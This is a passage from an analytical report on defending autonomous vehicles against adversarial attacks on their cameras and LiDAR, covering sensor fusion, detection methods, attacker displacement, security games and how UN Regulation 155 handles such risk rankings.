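The software also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 30% of the time and the LiDAR 10% of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, hiding something requires fooling both, which works 3% of the time, but creating a false object requires fooling only one, which works 37% of the time. If the car accepts only objects that both sensors report, hiding something works 37% of the time and creating a false object works 3% of the time. A manufacturer can therefore make one kind of attack harder only by making the other easier,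 unless it uses different rules for different situations.

Sensors also often disagree when there is no attack. Yahia and colleagues warn that a camera may miss a real obstacle in poor light that the LiDAR detects clearly, and a simple check would discard the obstacle as false. They suggest adding a thermal camera, which would detect only the background temperature where a mirror had created a false object. But a real object, such as a cold cardboard box, might look much the same.

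A car that has LiDAR doesn't necessarily use it to check its cameras. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two driving systems that also use LiDAR, and the systems' driving scores in simulation still fell by up to 99%. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light.

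### Comparing signs with a map

LiDAR can't read signs, but a map that lists every stop sign gives the car a second source to check against its camera. The car can then stop at a mapped sign even if the camera misses it. A sign that the camera sees but the map lacks is harder to handle, because it could be a fake or a genuine temporary sign at roadworks. A cautious car would stop if either source showed a stop sign, which defeats an attacker who hides a sign but not one who adds a fake.

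This gap is a problem for cars that remember signs after one detection, since they are already more vulnerable to fake signs than to hidden ones. A roadside transmitter could confirm temporary signs, but Kühr and colleagues say the security benefit of combining such digital signals with camera data is underexplored. Keeping a map up to date also costs money, and an old entry can make a car stop for a sign the city has removed.

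### Detecting patterns and training against them

Patch detection tries to recognise the attack itself. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, run two models on the same picture. One draws a box round each object and the other traces its outline. An object counts as a match if the two models give it the same label and their locations overlap enough, for example by 50%. If the first model reports ten objects, the second reports eight and six match, the matching shares are 6/10 and 6/8. The consistency score is their harmonic mean:

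*C = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67*

A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alarm. Chen and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks. They tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street pictures, with digital attacks that changed pixels across the whole image. The best area under the ROC curve was 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked picture scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9% of the time. Every pair exceeded 85% on this measure. The method also detected a physical patch that hid traffic signs, but one patch is little evidence about patches in general.

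The digital attacks targeted one model at a time. Many also damaged the other model, but the two usually made different mistakes, which the check could detect. The check would miss a pattern designed to produce the same mistake in both.

Adversarial training changes the model instead of adding a check. For each training picture, a program finds the alteration that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite it. Engineers can also train the model on photographs of stickers or laser spots. Kühr and colleagues mention a study in which researchers used the laser patterns from an attack to train a model to resist it. The extra computing is done before the car is on the road, so this defence adds none while the car is driving. However, it may not protect against attacks left out of the training, and it can make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

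A defence that works on photographs may not work in a car. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri classified 115 of the papers they surveyed as work on defences, but only 33 were specific to autonomous systems. They propose rating defences on speed, ability to handle new attacks, ease of interpretation and use of computing resources.

### Checks across time and exposure

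Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares images from three overlapping cameras and from successive moments. A sudden change, or a difference between two views of the same place, suggests an attack. They trained it to recognise the kind of blur that sound causes, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digitally added objects. In their simulations, it was more accurate than existing detectors and needed less computing power.

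A poster or patch would probably pass this check, because it stays in place and looks consistent from every camera. The detector therefore works better against sound and electromagnetic interference, which are near the bottom of the Irvine ranking, than against the printed attacks at the top.

High-dynamic-range imaging defends against blinding, in which an attacker shines a strong light into the lens. The camera combines pictures taken with different settings, or uses several light-sensitive elements for each pixel. Light that turns a long exposure white may leave enough detail in a short one. Kühr and colleagues demonstrated this on a test platform with hardware like that used in cars. A beam strong enough to overwhelm the shortest exposure would still blind the camera, and the technique does not defend against printed patterns. But many car cameras already have it, so it may be worth using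 even though the Irvine scores for light and lasers are low.

### False alarms and running costs

A check that examines 20 pictures a second looks at 72,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags one clean picture in 1,000, it raises 72 false alarms an hour. Having the car wait for several suspicious pictures in a row before reacting helps less than it seems to, because whatever made one clean picture look suspicious is usually in the next one too.

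Because attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a very good detector would be false. If it raised one false alarm in every 10,000 trips, it would have raised 1,500 over Waymo's 15 million trips in 2025, compared with at most about three harmful attacks if the company recorded them all. That would be tolerable if the car only saved a recording or slowed slightly in response, but not if it braked hard, since the car behind might hit it.

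The checks also use computing power that the driving software needs. Chen and colleagues say that many existing defences need too much computing power to run on limited hardware. Sahu and colleagues use only two successive moments because that was accurate enough and more would need extra memory and processing. Earlier researchers tried using generative AI models to remove an attacker's changes from LiDAR data. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) proposes a method that needs less computation.

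### How a depth check changes the ranking

A defence that people know about also affects which attacks they try. Suppose a manufacturer installs a depth check and this deters 90% of the people who would have used an attack that it catches. To recalculate the scores, the analyst has to separate attacks on signs from attacks on other objects, which the Irvine classes combine:

| Attack | Score before | Score after |
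|---|---|---|
| Printed picture of a sign | 1 | 1 |
| Patch on a sign | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3D object | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Printed picture of a pedestrian or car | 1 | 0.10 |
| Patch on a vehicle | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Coated camouflage stickers | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Laser and infrared light, sound | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Attacks on signs now rank first and second, so a map check may be the next defence to buy. Attacks that use 3D objects have moved up to third, and they can mislead the LiDAR that the new check depends on.

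The table assumes that everyone who is deterred gives up, but some may switch to another attack. This is called displacement. Suppose 100 people abandon a printed picture that worked 20% of the time, which prevents 20 successful attacks. If half of them switch to sign patches that work 6.67% of the time, about three successful attacks take their place. If half switch to fake signs that work 50% of the time, there are 25 new successes and the defence has made things worse. In general, if a share *s* of the deterred attackers switch, the benefit disappears when

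*s × p₂ × H₂ = p₁ × H₁*

where 1 is the old attack and 2 the new one.

### Brown and Cox's case against fixed probabilities

Displacement is part of a broader criticism of formulas like the one for priority. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. That method works for earthquakes, which don't respond to a risk assessment, but a terrorist can read the assessment and study the defences before choosing an attack.

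One of their examples is a ranking of five attacks. An attacker who expects the defender to have prepared for the top two, and who thinks the bottom two are unlikely to work, will choose the third. The attacker's response to the ranking then makes it wrong. Another attacker might copy whatever the ranking puts first, in which case a random order would have been just as accurate. By the same reasoning, if a prankster read the Irvine report and chose a poster, that choice would not be independent evidence that the report was right.

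Their main example doesn't require the attacker to see the ranking. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B and protects only that target. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then:

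- Protecting B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- Protecting both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

If the research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would always choose B and the conventional answer would be right. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker can learn. Attackers can learn a lot about a car model by testing patterns on a borrowed car of that model.

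Past success rates can mislead the defender too. In another invented example, attack A has succeeded 46% of the time and attack B 11%, so A seems to need the stronger defence. But skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled ones B:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
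| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B, so a defence that pushed them from A to B would roughly double each group's success rate. A vehicle database that didn't record attackers' skill could hide the same pattern.

Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Barry Ezell, whose work they had criticised, replied that they had repackaged limitations he had already identified. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he had not refuted their technical points, and that asking analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge could be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

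The criticism applies fully to a well-funded hijacker, who would test the target car first. It applies less to the people in the incident record, who mostly used whatever was at hand. Someone who throws eggs at a robotaxi probably hasn't compared the success rates of attacks, so a fixed estimate may describe such people quite well.

### A security game with two checks

Security games replace the fixed estimate with a model of the attacker's choice. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) explains that in a Stackelberg security game, the defender first decides how to divide limited resources among the targets. The attacker observes this strategy, then picks one target. The defender can also choose at random between several arrangements, so the attacker knows the odds of each but not which one is in force. People have used such games to plan wildlife protection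 and traffic enforcement.

Suppose a car's computer can run only one of two extra checks at a time. The invented numbers below are the expected harm from an attack:

| | Attacker uses a picture of a pedestrian | Attacker alters a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car runs the depth check | 1 | 10 |
| Car runs the sign check | 5 | 2 |

If the car always runs the depth check, the attacker alters a sign and the harm is 10. If it always runs the sign check, the attacker uses a picture and the harm is 5. If it runs the depth check with probability *x* and the sign check otherwise, the expected harm is *5 − 4x* from a picture and *2 + 8x* from an altered sign. These are equal when *x* is 25%, and the expected harm is 4 whatever the attacker does. No other value of *x* gives a lower worst case.

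A fixed ranking leads to a different choice. Irvine scores of 1 and 0.67 would divide attempts 60% to 40% between pictures and patches. The expected harm would then be 4.6 with the depth check and 3.8 with the sign check, so the manufacturer would always run the sign check. If attackers noticed and switched to pictures, the harm would rise to 5.

Random checking costs slightly more if the ranking is right (4 instead of 3.8), but saves more if attackers adapt (4 instead of 5). It is the better choice if more than one attacker in six adapts. The manufacturer therefore only needs to know whether the share of attackers who study its cars is clearly above or below a sixth.

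The game also depends on uncertain inputs. It assumes that the attacker knows the car's defences and that the defender knows what the attacker wants. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes these assumptions. The analyst assigns probabilities to what different attackers know and value, works out what each would choose, and calculates the likelihood of each attack from those choices. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents this method as a remedy for the shortcomings of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes using it to help a ship's owner manage the risk of piracy. For cars, the analyst would still have to estimate how many attackers are pranksters and how many are hijackers.

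### Recalculating the ranking and covering more attacks

A ranking can still be useful if analysts treat it as a description of the present. Before buying a defence, they can recalculate the ranking by asking what attackers would do next. They can also update it when equipment becomes cheaper or someone publishes a design that works on commercial cars. The ranking also helps them decide which attacks to include in a game, since a payoff table with every published attack would be unmanageable. Brown and Cox's objection applies mainly to analysts who calculate the probabilities once and then assume a new defence won't change them.

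Manufacturers can also limit displacement by choosing defences that cover several classes of attack. Suppose there are four equally likely attacks, each with an expected harm of 10. A narrow defence cuts the harm from one attack to 1, and a broad defence cuts the harm from each of the four to 8. If the probabilities stay fixed, the narrow defence looks slightly better, with an average harm of 7.75 instead of 8. But if attackers switch to whatever works best, the harm stays at 10 with the narrow defence and falls to 8 with the broad one.

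The depth check covers pictures of pedestrians, patches on vehicles and camouflage. Adding a map check would also cover many attacks on signs. Both checks could still fail. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that most work on defending LiDAR assumes the defence will usually succeed, and instead examines whether the car's safety controllers can keep it safe when perception remains wrong. A controller that slows the car whenever its sensors disagree could reduce the harm from many kinds of attack, including ones not yet invented. However, anyone who can make the sensors disagree could then slow down traffic.

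## Using rankings in vehicle rules and public policy

In many countries, a manufacturer already has to rank the security risks to a car before selling it. The main law is UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. But R155 lets the manufacturer decide how to rank the risks, and its list of threats doesn't include posters or stickers.

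### What R155 requires

R155 works through type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the processes it uses to manage cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, it must then:

- Carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, including how the vehicle's parts interact with each other and with outside systems.
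- Consider every threat listed in Annex 5, and "any other relevant risk".
- Add "proportionate" protection, using the measures in the annex where they are relevant and finding others where they are not enough.
- Test whether the protection works.

The authority then tests a sample of these protections, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated high, so the manufacturer's ranking influences what the authority checks. If a manufacturer rated sticker attacks low, as Kühr and colleagues did, the authority would be less likely to test protections against them than if the manufacturer rated them high, as Pavlitska and colleagues did.

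The sample also has to be small. The criteria in the Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) allow up to 17 days for approving a vehicle type, only two of them for repeating tests on it. Examiners give each requirement 0, 1 or 2 points. The vehicle passes if the average is at least 1.7, no requirement gets 0 and the physical tests are satisfactory. With ten requirements, seven scores of 2 and three of 1 would just meet the required average.

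Manufacturers can use ISO/SAE 21434 as evidence that they comply with R155, but R155 doesn't require them to. Under the Italian criteria, which draw on the UN's official interpretation of R155, the standard may be a "basis for evidencing and evaluating" a manufacturer's processes, but manufacturers don't need any particular certificate. Examiners following these criteria should also look for an estimate of "feasibility/likelihood" for every attack path. A manufacturer could therefore supplement the standard's rating of how easy an attack is with an estimate of how likely people are to use it, as in the Irvine ranking.

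Countries that apply R155 recognise one another's approvals, but *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) points out that there are no uniform criteria for deciding whether a particular vehicle is secure enough. To reduce differences in assessment, R155 requires authorities to share their methods in a database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment.

### Does the threat list cover an altered road?

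R155 defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. A stop sign is neither, but the software that misreads it runs on electronic components, and the misreading is a weakness that someone can exploit. The definition therefore seems broad enough to cover attacks on perception. The list of threats in Annex 5 is much narrower, and mostly concerns servers, messages, software updates and stolen data:

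| Irvine class | Nearest threat in Annex 5 |
|---|---|
| 2D printed images, 2D patches, coated camouflage stickers, 3D objects | None |
| Light projection | None for an image projected onto the road; possibly sensor interference for light shone into a lens |
| Laser and infrared light, sound, electromagnetic interference | "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" |

The list omits the top four classes in the Irvine ranking but arguably includes most of the bottom four. Even for those, the suggested protection is weak. For sensor interference, the annex lists security controls for systems with remote access, which would not stop a laser aimed at a LiDAR. Another entry covers tampering with the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A film stuck over a camera would probably fall under this entry.

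R155 covers printed images and patches only as "any other relevant risk". The risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues shows that a manufacturer can include them without changing the standard's method. A manufacturer would also struggle to defend leaving them out on the grounds that nobody has yet used one against a robotaxi. A manufacturer's testing process fails the Italian criteria if "assurance is assumed because there have been no known problems to date".

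### Rules for driverless cars, and countries outside R155

In June 2026, a UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method for checking vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States among the markets that endorsed them. The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A test of how a whole car responds to a false sign could fit better in this regulation than in R155, because it concerns driving as well as electronics.

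The EU also has its own type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the regulation as adopted covered vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route and cars that park themselves. The EU's AI Act adds little directly, because it leaves most vehicle requirements to type-approval law. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency audits manufacturers under R155 and interviews their staff.

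The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind R155. China has its own mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal examiner checks a risk ranking before a car goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would have to ask for a ranking through a safety standard or an investigation. California issues its own permits for driverless cars and could require a ranking from applicants.

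### What Chakraborty and Chen recommend

Chakraborty and Chen want engineers and policymakers to focus on the top three classes, starting with printed images. They also want future studies of attacks to include a risk assessment like theirs. They don't propose a particular law or test. The State of California paid for the work, but the report states that it is not a regulation and doesn't necessarily reflect the state's views.

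Policymakers are more likely to read Chakraborty and Chen's two-page brief than the full report, but the brief's table lists only seven of the eight attack classes. The missing class, 3D objects, is the only one of the top four that can mislead LiDAR through its shape. A regulator who wrote tests from the brief's table could leave out 3D objects.

The recommendation is a reasonable starting point for tests, since printed images rank first under every scoring rule and cost almost nothing to test. But it would be a poor reason to ignore lasers, because the scores don't account for how much harm an attack could do.

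### Four measures that a ranking could direct

| Measure | Who would act | Attacks it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | UNECE or NHTSA would set them; approval authorities or manufacturers would run them | Printed images, patches, 3D objects |
| Incident reporting | Manufacturers and robotaxi operators would report to regulators | All, especially those that look like faults |
| Inspection and repair | Cities and road authorities | Patches on signs, false signs, painted markings |
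| Penalties | Legislators, police and prosecutors | Attacks with visible equipment or an identifiable attacker |

The evidence is strongest for required tests, because the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues revealed differences between cars that no general rating of "stickers" could have predicted. Those tests were also quick enough to fit into even the Italian schedule. Required tests should cover false signs as well as hidden ones, and examiners should record what the car does as well as what appears on its display.

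The surer examiners want to be, the fewer attacks they can test. To rule out, at the usual 95% level, that a pattern works on one approach in 20, they would need to see it fail 59 times in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Testing ten patterns would take 590 approaches. A regulator can't require 59 approaches for every published attack, but a ranking could help it choose which ten to test. The regulator could also set a minimum list, so that a manufacturer can't avoid a test by giving an attack a low rating.

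Incident reporting would build on duties that R155 already imposes. Manufacturers must monitor cars on the road, keep data that lets investigators analyse attempted attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks. But a manufacturer can report only the attacks it recognises. If a car brakes for a poster, the company may record a perception fault and retrain the model without investigating who put the poster there.

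Regulators could use a report form that separates confirmed attacks, suspected attacks and unexplained errors, and require companies to keep the sensor recordings for all three. Suppose a company has 400 unexplained stops in a year and reports no attacks. If an independent reviewer checks a random 100 of those stops and finds an attack poster at two of them, the best estimate for the year is about eight. Regulators should collect company records as well as criminal complaints, because complaints covered only some of the incidents in Denver. Better reporting wouldn't stop attacks directly, but it would provide the data that the ranking most lacks.

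Inspecting signs and markings limits how long an alteration lasts. If people alter signs at random times and a city inspects them every 30 days, an altered sign stays up for 15 days on average, or 3.5 days with weekly inspections. Robotaxis could help with inspections by reporting signs that differ from their maps. Repairs would also help human drivers, so the city would benefit even if nobody attacks a car.

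The evidence for inspection is indirect. Studies show that altered signs and road surfaces can affect driving software, but they don't show that more frequent repairs prevent accidents. An inspector may also mistake a natural-looking patch for an ordinary sticker and leave it. Inspection doesn't help against a laser that someone packs up after a minute or a film on a parked car, and a city may have no right to remove a poster from private land. Inspection therefore suits patches on public signs much better than printed images, the top-ranked class.

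Penalties would matter most where the law is unclear, as it seemed to be at first for the egg-throwing in Denver. A law against interfering with a car's sensors or perception would let police act before anyone gets hurt. It would need to require intent, or it could punish people who wear computed patterns to avoid surveillance cameras.

The Denver case supports defining the offence more clearly, but not lengthening sentences. For an attacker with a 1% chance of being caught, a $2,000 fine amounts to an average penalty of only $20. Raising the chance to 10% would increase that average to $200, as would raising the fine to $20,000. Penalties therefore work best against conspicuous attacks, but these already score low in the Irvine ranking, and a protester who wants publicity may even welcome a court case.

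### Would a published ranking help attackers?

Brown and Cox warn that attackers can read a risk assessment too, and their warning also applies to an official ranking of attacks on cars. How much this matters depends on what the regulator publishes.

A ranking of broad attack classes gives attackers little that isn't already public. Most people can work out that a poster is cheaper than a laser, and a score of 1 doesn't help them make a poster that works. Research papers and released code give attackers far more help. Publishing the ranking also lets cities learn which attacks to inspect for and lets outside researchers correct the ratings.

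Test results for a named car are much more sensitive, so there is good reason to withhold the name, as Wang and colleagues did. A manufacturer's full risk assessment may be even more useful to an attacker because it can show which risks the company accepted. R155 already provides for this by requiring manufacturers to give the authority enough information for its checks and requiring the authority to keep their trade secrets and know-how confidential.

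A sensible compromise would be to publish the classes, scores and the reasons for them, but hold back working patterns and the names of vulnerable models until the manufacturer has had time to fix them. The delay needs a limit, because if a regulator kept results secret indefinitely, owners would not know that their car misses altered stop signs, and the manufacturer would have less reason to repair it.

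### Would a mandated list protect against old attacks?

The objection to putting a ranking into law is stronger, and regulators have already faced it with Annex 5. Participants in a 2022 workshop on R155 concluded that the regulation had its effect mainly through its requirements for risk assessment. They warned that Annex 5 should not become "the primary focus or the checklist", because the requirements could then be less effective, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). In 2023, an expert from the engineering organisation SAE International said that the annex's entries on false messages could restrict how manufacturers design cars, depending on how authorities interpreted them, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) reports.

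The Irvine ranking would have the same problem, since it is older than the research on "Proceed" signs. A regulator who had copied its eight classes into law in 2024 would now be testing for patches but not for a newer attack that is just as cheap. Manufacturers might also train their software to recognise the exact patterns in the official test, leaving it vulnerable to slightly different ones.

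A list of attacks can serve as a minimum. R155 already requires manufacturers to consider risks beyond those in Annex 5. Under the Italian criteria, a manufacturer fails if it takes protections from a catalogue without considering how they help its own vehicles, or if it treats risk assessment as a "one-off" activity. These rules reduce the danger of relying on a checklist, but they depend on examiners knowing about attacks that aren't on the list.

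Another reply is periodic revision. R155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, and countries propose changes to the threat list. In April 2026, the UK proposed amending Annex 5 to deal with risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. R155 already requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer, so the rules leave a gap for cyberattacks that could reach the car through the operator's remote-control workstations. The proposal developed an earlier one, which suggests that even an accepted problem can take several meetings to resolve.

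The law could require cars to respond safely to altered signs and false objects, while the ranking and the list of attacks to test each year could go in guidance, which is faster to revise. Regulators could review the list annually, when manufacturers' reports arrive, and sooner if a published attack worked on a commercial car, equipment became much cheaper or someone confirmed an attack on a road. Examiners could also choose some patterns at random and keep them secret until the test, so that manufacturers couldn't prepare only for the patterns being tested.

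Old attacks shouldn't automatically be dropped from the ranking, because old cars stay on the road. R155 requires manufacturers to manage security until the last vehicle of a type is out of use, but in May 2026 Germany asked the UN working group what happens if a manufacturer has ceased operations. In that case, a revised ranking could identify a new danger to the manufacturer's cars with no company left to fix it.
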